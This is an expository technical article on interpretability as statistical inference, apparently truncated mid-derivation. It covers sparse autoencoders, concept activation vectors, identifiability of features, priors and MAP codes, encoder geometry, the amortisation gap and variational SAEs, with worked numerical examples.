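# Estimating Interpretable Features from Neural Network Activations: Identifiability and Uncertainty

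## Activations, features and what it means to estimate them

A trained neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation, which anyone with access to the network can record for any input. Interpretability researchers use these recordings to find out what a network represents, such as whether a passage is in French or mentions a bridge. A feature is a property that researchers suppose the network represents, and they usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. They can't observe features directly, so they infer them from a finite set of recordings, using methods that make assumptions. This makes finding features a statistical problem. The recordings may not be enough to determine the features, and the estimates may change when someone repeats the work.

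### Recording activations

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of length $d$ for each token. Each layer adds to that vector. Its attention part brings in information from other tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The vector after layer $\ell$ is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

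$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the bare token and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts.

To collect data, a researcher picks a layer and a body of text, runs the network and saves the vector at every token. The $n$ saved vectors form the rows of a data matrix $X$ of size $n \times d$. A thousand documents of 500 tokens each give half a million rows, but these are not all independent observations, because tokens in the same document share a context. If a label belongs to a whole sentence, researchers can average the rows of its tokens. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that recasts interpretability as statistical inference, does this with film reviews. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) chose to record the residual stream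 halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, partly because they expected abstract features there.

### More features than dimensions

Each column of the matrix is one neuron, and reading the matrix column by column is often difficult because few neurons are as simple as one that fires only on the word "blue". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, a property known as polysemanticity. There is little reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be easier to interpret. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special. The residual stream has no such function, so a feature may point in any direction.

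The standard explanation has two parts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the strength of the concept in an activation is roughly the length of the activation along it. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network encodes more features than it has dimensions. Together they give the model

$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j D_j, \qquad m > d, \quad \text{most } z_j = 0.$$

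Here $x$ is one activation. The vectors $D_1,\dots,D_m$ are atoms, and together they form the dictionary. The list $z$ of coefficients is the code.

Suppose three features are packed into two neurons, with atoms 120 degrees apart at $D_1=(1,0)$, $D_2=(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $D_3=(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first neuron responds to all three features, so it is polysemantic. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the activation is $(1,0)$. Its inner product with each of the other two atoms is $-\tfrac12$, so a readout that discards negative values recovers the right answer. If all three features are present at equal strength, the atoms cancel and the activation is $(0,0)$, the same as when no feature is present. Packing works only when features seldom occur together, which is why the model requires sparse codes.

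How well this describes real language models is still open. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Barez and colleagues cite 2024 work in which polysemanticity arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. They also cite many representations that straight directions describe badly, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Sparse autoencoders and concept vectors

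The workhorse for fitting the model is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from sparse codes. It has an encoder, a sparsifier $\sigma$ and a decoder:

$$p = Wx + b, \qquad z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + c.$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j \lVert D_j\rVert_2\right].$$

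The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second punishes large codes, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. One unit of the SAE, meaning an atom $D_j$ with the encoder weights that compute its coefficient $z_j$, is a latent. (Many papers, including that of Templeton and colleagues, call latents "features". The separate word is useful because a latent is something a researcher has fitted, while a feature is something the network is supposed to have.)

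The factor $\lVert D_j\rVert_2$ prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling. Doubling the length of an atom and halving its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so without the factor, training could drive the penalty towards zero by making codes tiny and atoms long, with no gain in sparsity. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by weighting each coefficient by the length of its atom, while other researchers force every atom to have length 1.

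The variants in common use differ mainly in the sparsifier.

| Variant | What the sparsifier keeps | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Every positive entry of $p$ | The penalty controls sparsity, and it also shrinks the coefficients that survive |
| TopK | The $k$ largest entries for each activation | At most $k$ latents are active, with no penalty to tune |
| BatchTopK | The $Bk$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ activations | Some activations use more latents than others; after training, one global threshold replaces the batch rule |
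| JumpReLU | Entries above a threshold learned for each latent | Each latent has its own cut-off, and training needs approximate gradients |

The ReLU version with its penalty is the original design, and researchers now use it mostly as a baseline. Its best-known demonstration at scale came in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues trained three of these SAEs, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, so a dictionary's nominal size is a poor measure of how many features researchers have found.

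An SAE works without labels, and a researcher finds out afterwards what its latents respond to. A concept activation vector (CAV) starts from the other end. The researcher names a concept, collects activations from examples that have it and examples that lack it, and fits a direction that separates the two sets. One way is to train a linear classifier and take the unit vector perpendicular to its decision boundary. A simpler way is to subtract the mean of the second set from the mean of the first:

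$$v = \frac{\bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}}{\lVert \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}\rVert_2}.$$

The score $v^\top x$ then says how far a new activation lies in the direction of the concept.

### The quantity a claim is about

Statisticians call the quantity that a claim is about the estimand, and the recipe that turns data into a guess at it the estimator. Claims about features tend to slide between several estimands. Someone who says that a network "has a feature for medical text" may mean any of these:

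- a direction: the unit vector along which medical content varies, where the error is an angle;
- a code: how strongly the feature is present in this particular token, where the error is a difference between two numbers;
- a subspace: a plane or larger space that holds the information, in which no single axis has any special standing;
- a label: the statement that "medical text" is a good description of what a latent responds to.

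Evidence for one of these need not support another. Templeton and colleagues checked labels by asking a second model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate from 0 to 3 how well a description matched the text on which a latent fired. High ratings support the label, but they are not evidence that a second training run would produce the same direction. A ReLU SAE can also get the direction right while the penalty makes every coefficient in the code too small.

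The estimand also depends on the inputs. Suppose we fit one CAV for medical text against random web pages and another against legal documents. Even with unlimited examples, the two CAVs would point in different directions, because the second comparison removes whatever medical and legal prose have in common. To define the estimand completely, we therefore need to specify the network, the layer, the population of inputs and the comparison.

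### When data can settle the answer

Suppose a café sells coffee and buns, always together, for 5 euros the pair. A pile of receipts will never reveal the price of a coffee: 3.50 and 1.50 fit every receipt, and so do 2 and 3. The prices are not identifiable from this kind of data. In the formal definition, a model with parameters $\theta$ is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of observations,

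$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'},$$

so that unlimited data of the given kind would single out one answer.

If two features always occur together at equal strength $s$, the activations alone cannot determine their separate directions. The activation contains $s(D_1 + D_2)$, and for any vector $\delta$ the pair $D_1+\delta$, $D_2-\delta$ gives the same sum. A single merged atom $D_1+D_2$ reconstructs the activation just as well, and its penalty in the SAE loss is never higher because $\lVert D_1+D_2\rVert \le \lVert D_1\rVert + \lVert D_2\rVert$. Training will therefore tend to return a single latent whether or not the network treats the two properties separately.

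Some ambiguity is harmless, and definitions of identifiability allow for it by specifying which symmetries are acceptable. Swapping two atoms along with their coefficients changes only the numbering of the latents, which is arbitrary. Lengthening an atom and shrinking its coefficient in proportion leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and fixing the length of the atoms removes this ambiguity. Flipping the sign of both an atom and its coefficient also leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but a ReLU SAE rules this out by keeping codes non-negative. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* that order and sign generally cannot be resolved, because no rule determines which variable comes first or whether a horizontal position should increase from left to right.

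For some purposes, it is enough to know a representation up to rotation, since rotation preserves all distances and angles. But a dictionary known only up to rotations of its code is useless for naming features, because any mixture of atoms would count as an atom. Assuming sparsity rules this out, because rotating a code with three nonzero entries usually makes many of the zero entries nonzero. The allowed transformations also affect how closely two representations match. Nelson and colleagues compared two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch between their representations was 0.219 of the diameter of the space when coordinates could only be reordered and flipped, 0.150 with a rigid transformation and rescaling, and 0.131 with any linear map. These are distances between whole networks, not SAE dictionaries, but they show that a claim that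 two runs agree means little unless it specifies the allowed transformations.

Nelson and colleagues also separate two properties that earlier work ran together. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the representations from any two perfect solutions of the same training problem on unlimited data, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of allowed symmetries. The method is statistically identifiable, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

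$$\lVert f - h\circ f' \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

It is structurally identifiable if there are real factors $u$ behind the data and every perfect solution recovers them:

$$\lVert h\circ f - u \rVert \le \epsilon \quad \text{for some } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Statistical identifiability means that repeated fits agree with one another, while structural identifiability means that they agree with the truth. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, with a somewhat larger tolerance, because answers that are all close to $u$ are also close to each other. The converse is false. For example, if the café accountant follows a rule to prefer the most equal prices, every pile of receipts yields 2.50 for the coffee and 2.50 for the bun, which is wrong if the coffee costs 3.50. Agreement between training runs is therefore evidence only of statistical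 identifiability.

Barez and colleagues state the structural version for SAEs, in which activations arise as $x = D^*z^* + \text{noise}$ and training recovers the true dictionary $D^*$ and codes $z^*$ up to order and scale. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the statistical version and proves that codes are nearly identifiable under a geometric condition on the dictionary.

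### Four ways to be wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. The distinction matters because more data, the usual remedy, helps only with estimation error.

Estimation error comes from having limited data, as in a small opinion poll. A poll of 100 voters on an evenly split question has a standard error of 5 percentage points; with 10,000 voters, it falls to half a point. A CAV fitted to 50 examples varies from sample to sample for the same reason, and more examples reduce the variation. The paper also counts variation across random seeds and settings as estimation error, but this variation can have other causes. Results may differ across seeds because the sample is small, in which case more data will help. If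 they still differ on a very large sample, either the optimiser is getting stuck or the data don't determine the answer.

A class of explanations is misspecified when none of its members fits well. For example, a straight line can't capture the seasonal cycle in daily temperatures, even if ten more years of readings determine the slope of the best line very precisely. *The Dead Salmons* measures misspecification by residual risk, the lowest average error that any explanation in the class can reach, and suggests that estimating it could help address disputes over whether features are linear. In practice, measured error can also have other sources. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which includes whatever a sparse linear model cannot express, but also the effects of shrinkage caused by the penalty and any shortfall in training.

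The prices in the café example are non-identifiable, and a million more receipts of the same kind would not change that. Identifying them would take a different kind of observation, such as a customer who buys only a coffee, or an additional defensible assumption. Error bars would not reveal the problem, because the accountant who splits prices evenly could resample the receipts a thousand times and still report a zero-width interval around the wrong price. *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit equally well, rather than one arbitrary member of it. It counts concept vectors among the cases at risk, because they presuppose that unknown concepts generate the activations through an unknown function, and many pairs of concepts and functions can produce the same activations. Labels narrow the possibilities and can identify a separating direction,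 but this does not show that the network itself uses that direction as a variable.

A classifier may be able to extract a concept from a network's activations even if the network doesn't compute that concept, because the information may already be in the input tokens. Inferring the computation from the classifier's success is like using a library's loan count to report how many books people read. The count may be exact and the claim still false, and counting more loans makes the estimate of borrowing more precise without measuring reading. To support a claim about what the network computes, the researcher has to measure something else. Otherwise, the researcher has to claim less.

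These failures can occur together, and fixing one can hide another. For example, a larger sample makes estimates of a misspecified model agree more closely, which looks like progress even though the model is still misspecified.

### True features or useful summaries

Researchers disagree about what they are estimating when they estimate features. On the realist view, a network implements a particular computation with particular variables, and the task is to find those variables. Two substantially different dictionaries for the same layer therefore cannot both be right. On the pragmatic view, features are summaries that people construct, and a good one lets them predict or steer the network's behavior. Two different dictionaries may then both be good, perhaps for different jobs.

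Realists can point to latents that have clear meanings and that change the network's output in the way those meanings suggest when researchers raise or lower them. Templeton and colleagues report many. Pragmatists can answer that several decompositions often reconstruct the activations equally well, and Barez and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximation among others. *The Dead Salmons* takes the pragmatic side but argues that its statistical requirements apply to both views. A realist needs structural identifiability, since evidence that fits several algorithms equally well cannot reveal which one the network runs. A pragmatist doesn't need a true dictionary, but still needs a baseline and an error estimate, because a summary can look useful on a task where an arbitrary one would have done as well.

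## Choosing a probability model for the activations

Many decompositions reproduce the same activations equally well, so anyone who fits features has to assume something about how the hidden factors behave. A probability model states that assumption openly. It describes how an activation could arise: draw a vector of hidden factors $z$ from some distribution, which statisticians call the prior, then mix the factors linearly and add noise,

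$$x = Dz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim p(z), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension. Four families of model cover most of what practitioners fit, and they differ mainly in the prior.

### Gaussian, independent, sparse and clustered factors

In factor analysis, the factors are Gaussian, there are fewer of them than dimensions, and each dimension has its own noise variance. If $W$ holds the directions and the diagonal matrix $\Psi$ holds the noise variances, the activations have covariance $WW^\top + \Psi$. Replacing $W$ with $WQ$ for any rotation $Q$ leaves the distribution of the activations unchanged, because $(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WW^\top$, so the two sets of axes can't be distinguished with any amount of data. Factor analysis therefore determines a subspace but not the individual features within it. Principal component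 analysis (PCA) returns specific axes only because it chooses orthogonal ones in order of variance. A network's features need not be orthogonal, and PCA can't return more than $d$ of them from $d$-dimensional activations.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for factors that are statistically independent and not Gaussian. Two independent Gaussian factors of equal variance produce a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle. If the factors instead have Laplace distributions, with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, the cloud has four arms that point along the axes. Uniqueness theorems give the conditions under which the factors can be recovered. However, standard ICA allows no more factors than dimensions, which rules out superposition. Independence is also a strong assumption for text, since a passage that mentions Paris is more likely than average to be in French.

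Sparse coding, which includes SAEs, assumes that only a few factors are active in each activation vector. This assumption allows the model to have more factors than dimensions. The usual prior still treats the factors as independent, so the model amounts to noisy ICA with extra factors.

A mixture model divides the activation space into regions instead of using a single global list of directions. In a mixture of factor analysers, region $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$ and its own few axes, the columns of $W_k$, and an activation from that region is $x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon$.

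| Model | Hidden factors | Number of factors | What the fit returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Gaussian | Fewer than $d$ | A subspace with arbitrary axes |
| ICA | Independent, non-Gaussian | At most $d$ in the standard form | Individual directions |
| Sparse coding | Few active at once | Can exceed $d$ | Atoms, and one code per activation |
| Mixture of factor analysers | One region, plus a Gaussian offset | A few local axes per region | Centres, local subspaces and region probabilities |

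Mixtures represent combinations of features less compactly than sparse codes do. A sparse code can represent ten unrelated yes-or-no features with ten atoms, while a plain clustering may need a region for each of their $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Local axes within each region reduce this problem by capturing some of the variation.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted twelve mixtures of factor analysers to residual-stream activations from the open-weight language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten axes per region, and was trained on 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one centred on the token "National", and others covered a broad theme such as film genres. A single concept can also span several regions. In a sample of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61%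 shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and emotions, for example, covered a whole neighbourhood.

For any activation, the fitted mixture gives a probability for each region, which statisticians call its responsibility:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\, \mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}, \qquad C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the region's overall share of the data. An ordinary SAE offers nothing comparable. The responsibilities take the fitted regions as given, however, so they leave out the chance that a second training run would have drawn the regions differently.

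Shafran and colleagues also compared the mixtures with published SAEs. Interpretable parts made up 96% of a typical mixture decomposition by length, against 29% for the SAEs. This comparison covered only 50 activations per method, and the methods were scored differently. A mixture decomposition has two parts, while an SAE sums many latents, which a language model judged against existing descriptions. Their causal test, which is more informative, replaces the part of an activation that is supposed to carry a variable, such as an entity's continent, and checks whether the network's answer changes accordingly. On the continent task in Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7 and the SAE 71.7. But on a multiple-choice task in Llama, the mixture scored 70.5, behind PCA at 74.3, so the better prior depends on the variable.

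### The SAE loss as the most probable code

The loss of a ReLU SAE follows from the sparse coding model once we choose a prior. Suppose the dictionary is known, its atoms have length 1, and each coefficient has a Laplace prior with density proportional to $e^{-|z_j|/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the typical size of a coefficient. Bayes' rule gives $p(z \mid x) \propto p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

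$$-\log p(z \mid x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_j |z_j| + \text{const}.$$

The squared error comes from the Gaussian noise and the penalty comes from the prior. Multiplying by $2s^2$ doesn't move the minimum, so the most probable code is

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \; \lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2s^2}{\tau}.$$

If codes must be non-negative, the prior becomes an exponential distribution and the algebra is the same. Statisticians call $\hat z$ the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret the SAE objective as MAP estimation, building on work on sparse coding in neuroscience from the 1990s. Under this interpretation, the penalty weight $\lambda$ should be large when the noise is large compared with typical coefficients.

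In practice, training also has to learn the dictionary. The full likelihood of a dictionary averages over every code that could have produced each activation. SAE training uses only one code per activation, so it ignores uncertainty about the codes while learning the dictionary.

A coefficient can be exactly zero in the MAP code even when the posterior $p(z \mid x)$ puts substantial probability on positive values, so a zero does not establish that the feature is absent. Suppose there is one atom, its coefficient cannot be negative, $s = 0.2$, $\tau = 0.5$, and the activation extends 0.07 along the atom. The MAP coefficient is $\max(0,\ 0.07 - s^2/\tau) = \max(0,\ -0.01) = 0$. The posterior is a Gaussian centred at $-0.01$ with standard deviation 0.2, cut off below zero. It peaks at zero, but almost all of its probability lies on other values. Its mean is about 0.16, and there is a 5% chance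 that the coefficient exceeds 0.39. *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a wider class of shrinkage priors, which pull irrelevant parameters towards zero but leave appreciable probability on small non-zero values.

A spike-and-slab prior can represent a feature's absence because it makes the coefficient exactly zero with some probability (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a broad distribution (the slab). The posterior then gives an inclusion probability, the chance that the coefficient is not zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Sparse Identification of Dynamical Systems via Bayesian Model Averaging* (2026) computes inclusion probabilities for candidate terms in equations of motion, and only at the end applies a threshold, such as 0.5, to select terms. An SAE makes each feature active or inactive without first computing an inclusion probability.

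### Two atoms that nearly coincide

The cost of reporting a single code is easy to calculate when two atoms are similar. Take two unit atoms with cosine similarity 0.95, about 18 degrees apart. Suppose that exactly one of them is present, with coefficient 1, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the noise is 0.2 per dimension. Now observe an activation that lies exactly on atom 1. Its squared distance to atom 1 is 0, and its squared distance to atom 2 is $2 - 2(0.95) = 0.1$. The odds in favour of atom 1 are

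$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.1 - 0}{2 \times 0.2^2}\right) = \exp(1.25) \approx 3.5,$$

and its posterior probability is $3.5/4.5 \approx 0.78$. Even a perfect match leaves a 22% chance that the other atom produced the activation. An SAE whose encoder worked flawlessly would report atom 1 at full strength, with no probability attached. Across many activations that really do contain atom 1, noise pushes about 21% closer to atom 2, and for those the reported code names the wrong atom.

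The answer depends heavily on the noise. With $s = 0.1$ the odds become $\exp(5)$, about 148 to 1. We cannot tell from a trained SAE which odds are right, because the MAP code depends on $s$ and $\tau$ only through $\lambda = 2s^2/\tau$. The pairs $s = 0.2,\ \tau = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1,\ \tau = 0.125$ both give $\lambda = 0.16$ and the same codes, but they imply very different confidence in those codes. Computing probabilities therefore requires a separate estimate of the noise. The reconstruction error is only a rough guide, because it also reflects misspecification.

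Keeping the probability also changes the loss. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) treats each feature as present with probability $r$. The variance of the feature's presence, $r(1-r)$, adds to the expected reconstruction error. It is zero when $r$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $r$ is one half. The usual loss omits this variance, which is $0.78 \times 0.22 \approx 0.17$ for atom 1 in the example.

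### Separate codes for neighbouring tokens

The SAE penalty is a sum over tokens as well as atoms, so the corresponding prior is a product, $p(z_1,\dots,z_T) = \prod_t p(z_t)$. Lubana and colleagues point out that this prior makes the codes of different tokens independent and keeps the expected number of active features the same at every position in a passage. In the language models they examined, however, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and a context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the next activation.

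The independence assumption is a prior, so an SAE can still assign similar codes to neighbouring tokens, but the loss doesn't reward consistency between them. Lubana and colleagues propose predicting each activation from its context and applying the independence assumption only to the part that the context doesn't predict.

Image models present the same problem across space. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves that shuffling the patches of an image along with their codes leaves the SAE loss unchanged. Its replacement prior splits each code into a smooth part, which neighbouring patches tend to share, and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic data, this prior recovered the true concepts better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings, though the researchers had built the spatial structure it describes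 into the data. On activations from DINOv2, a vision network, the latents matched whole regions better, but the reconstructions lost fine spatial detail.

### Geometry built into the encoder

An SAE's encoder adds further assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the sparsifier as projecting the encoder's raw output onto a set of permitted codes, and argues that this set limits the shape of the region where a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active wherever $w^\top x + b > 0$, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore isolate a concept only if a single flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. For example, it can't isolate a small cluster near the origin with larger clusters around it.

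With TopK, a latent is active only if its value is among the $k$ largest, so its boundaries depend on the other latents. TopK can therefore isolate concepts that differ in angle. But $k$ is the same for every activation, whether the concept varies along two dimensions or fifty. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures the distances from the activation to a set of learned points and returns non-negative weights that sum to 1.

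| Encoder | Where one latent is active | Concepts it can isolate | Adapts to concepts of different dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat cut | Yes |
| JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat cut | Yes |
| TopK | A union of pyramids from the origin | Separable by angle | No |
| SpaDE | An area around a learned point | Separable by distance | Yes |

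Experiments on clusters of artificial data tested these predictions. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but at most 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In 128 dimensions, with clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained more than 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension.

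These experiments show that the encoder restricts what an SAE can find. They are weaker evidence about which encoder suits language models, because the clusters had the properties that SpaDE was built to handle and the experiments included only concepts that exclude one another. SpaDE also produced the cleanest latents for parts of speech in a small transformer and for ten image classes in DINOv2, but those categories are exclusive too. Because SpaDE's weights sum to 1, its reconstruction is essentially a weighted average of atoms, which makes it similar to a mixture model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes the same distinction between methods that treat concepts as directions, whose reconstructions fill a cone, and methods that treat them as points, whose reconstructions stay inside a bounded shape.

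### One function for every code

The derivation of the MAP code assumed that someone solves a minimisation problem for each activation. Classical sparse coding does this, but the cost is high with millions of tokens. An SAE amortises the work: it learns one fixed function $f$ and uses $f(x)$ as its guess for every $x$. The difference in loss between the guess and the best code,

$$\mathcal{L}(x, f(x)) - \min_z \mathcal{L}(x, z) \;\ge\; 0,$$

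is the amortisation gap.

The earlier example of three atoms at 120 degrees in a plane shows why a simple encoder cannot close the gap. If at most two features are present at a time, with positive strengths, every activation lies between two neighbouring atoms, and solving for its code gives the unique correct answer. For a single ReLU latent with encoder weights $w$ to recover the strength of feature 1, its output must not change when feature 2 or feature 3 is also present, so $w^\top D_2 = w^\top D_3 = 0$. But the three atoms sum to zero, so $w^\top D_1 = -w^\top D_2 - w^\top D_3 = 0$. The latent therefore cannot respond to feature 1 at all, and any encoder of this form must get some codes wrong.

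O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version. When there are more features than dimensions and two or more features can be active together, an encoder made of one linear map and a nonlinearity has a non-zero gap, even if the true codes are recoverable. In their synthetic tests, the codes from sparse coding had a correlation with the true codes more than 10% higher than the SAE's. The results on GPT-2, an early language model, were less clear. An encoder with an extra hidden layer gave latents that were easier to describe (a median F1 score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the SAE), but solving for each activation's codes separately did no better than the SAE on that score and reconstructed the activations slightly worse. The researchers attributed this to an implementation they had not optimised.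 The F1 score also measures how easily the latents can be described, not how accurate the codes are.

More recently, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* listed the near-linear encoder among the main obstacles to reproducible codes. Multistep encoders aim to narrow the gap between the encoder's output and the exact MAP code. But even a perfect encoder, like the one in the example of the two similar atoms, returns only a single code without a probability.

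### Variational SAEs

A variational autoencoder is the standard way to combine amortisation with a posterior. Its encoder outputs a distribution for each input instead of a point, and several researchers have tried to build SAEs on this plan. In the version that Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, examine, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $v_j$ for each latent. Training draws a random code $z_j = \mu_j + \sqrt{v_j}\,\epsilon_j$ with standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon_j$, keeps the $k$ largest entries in absolute value, and minimises

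$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the Gaussian with means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$. The last term revives latents that have stopped firing. The middle term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution strays from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + v_j - 1 - \log v_j\right).$$

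The name suggests that $v_j$ measures uncertainty about feature $j$. To see what training actually asks of it, leave out the selection step and take atoms of length 1. Averaged over the noise, the reconstruction error is then $\lVert x - D\mu\rVert_2^2 + \sum_j v_j$, ignoring the decoder's bias. The terms that involve $v_j$ are therefore $v_j + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(v_j - \log v_j)$, and their minimum lies at

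$$v_j = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2}.$$

The variance is the same for every latent and every activation. It reflects how much noise the decoder can tolerate at the chosen $\beta$, not whether the feature is present. Selection complicates the calculation, but the variance still describes one code under one trained dictionary. It doesn't measure how far the atoms would move with a new seed or a new sample of text. A Gaussian also can't assign positive probability to the coefficient being exactly zero.

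Treating the latents as independent given the activation adds another error by understating the uncertainty in the coefficients of similar atoms. Suppose two atoms have cosine similarity 0.95, the noise is 0.2 per dimension, and both coefficients have standard Gaussian priors. The activation then determines the sum of the coefficients well, but not how it divides between them. The exact posterior standard deviation of each coefficient is 0.48. The formula above, with $\beta = 2s^2 = 0.08$ to match the noise, gives only 0.20 because it ignores that one coefficient may rise while the other falls.

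Public implementations often do not learn a variance at all. Baker and Li note that they fix it at 1 by default and never sample, in which case the divergence reduces to $\tfrac12\lVert\mu\rVert_2^2$. The supposedly variational SAE is then a TopK SAE with a penalty on squared coefficients. To test this equivalence in practice, they trained both kinds on a one-layer language model, with up to 13 random seeds per configuration. At first the two differed by 37 to 183 times the typical variation between seeds. The researchers then matched five implementation details:

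- the gradual introduction of the divergence term;
- the form of the bias;
- the initial scale of the decoder;
- a projection applied to the decoder's gradient;
- the distribution of the initial weights.

With all five matched, the shares of variance explained differed by 0.0003, well within chance ($p = 0.39$). Results varied very little across seeds here, so a difference of many standard deviations could still be small in absolute terms. Even so, details missing from the stated loss functions can account for the whole difference between SAE variants from different codebases.

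When Baker and Li turned sampling on and let the network learn the sampling variance, the share of variance explained was 0.329, compared with 0.900 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Removing the divergence term raised it only to 0.351, so sampling caused nearly all of the drop. The model adds noise before it selects latents, and the smallest standard deviation the code permits, about 0.05, is much larger than the median gap of 0.0001 between the values on either side of the cut-off. At one setting, two passes of the same token through the same trained model selected sets of latents with an overlap (shared latents as a fraction of all latents in either set) of 0.109, compared with 0.067 for random choices.

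At the lowest noise level, the overlap was still only 0.292, although the share of variance explained recovered to 0.749. JumpReLU latents were steadier, at around 0.71 where sparsity was close to its target, but under heavier noise the number of active latents was far from that target.

These experiments covered only one layer of one small model, with 256 of 2,048 latents active on every token. That is far denser than the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, and latents may be less crowded around the cut-off in other settings. The unstable selections show how sensitive a sorting rule is to injected noise. They don't measure posterior uncertainty, since a feature can drop out simply because its rank was close to the cut-off.

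Baker and Li suggest putting the randomness in the choice of active latents, or using a prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability. *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) takes the second approach, with a spike-and-slab distribution in the encoder. The method was designed for problems such as recovering a signal from indirect measurements, so how well it works on language-model activations is an open question.

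### When several solutions fit equally well

Even with well-behaved sampling, a posterior built around one code can be far too narrow. Suppose two explanations of an activation fit equally well. In the first, feature $j$ is present with coefficient 1, and in the second it is absent and other atoms account for the activation. Let each explanation on its own determine the coefficient to within a standard deviation of 0.05. If explanation $i$ has probability $\omega_i$, mean $m_i$ and variance $u_i$, and $\bar m$ is the overall mean, then

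$$\mathrm{Var}(z_j \mid x) = \sum_i \omega_i u_i + \sum_i \omega_i (m_i - \bar m)^2.$$

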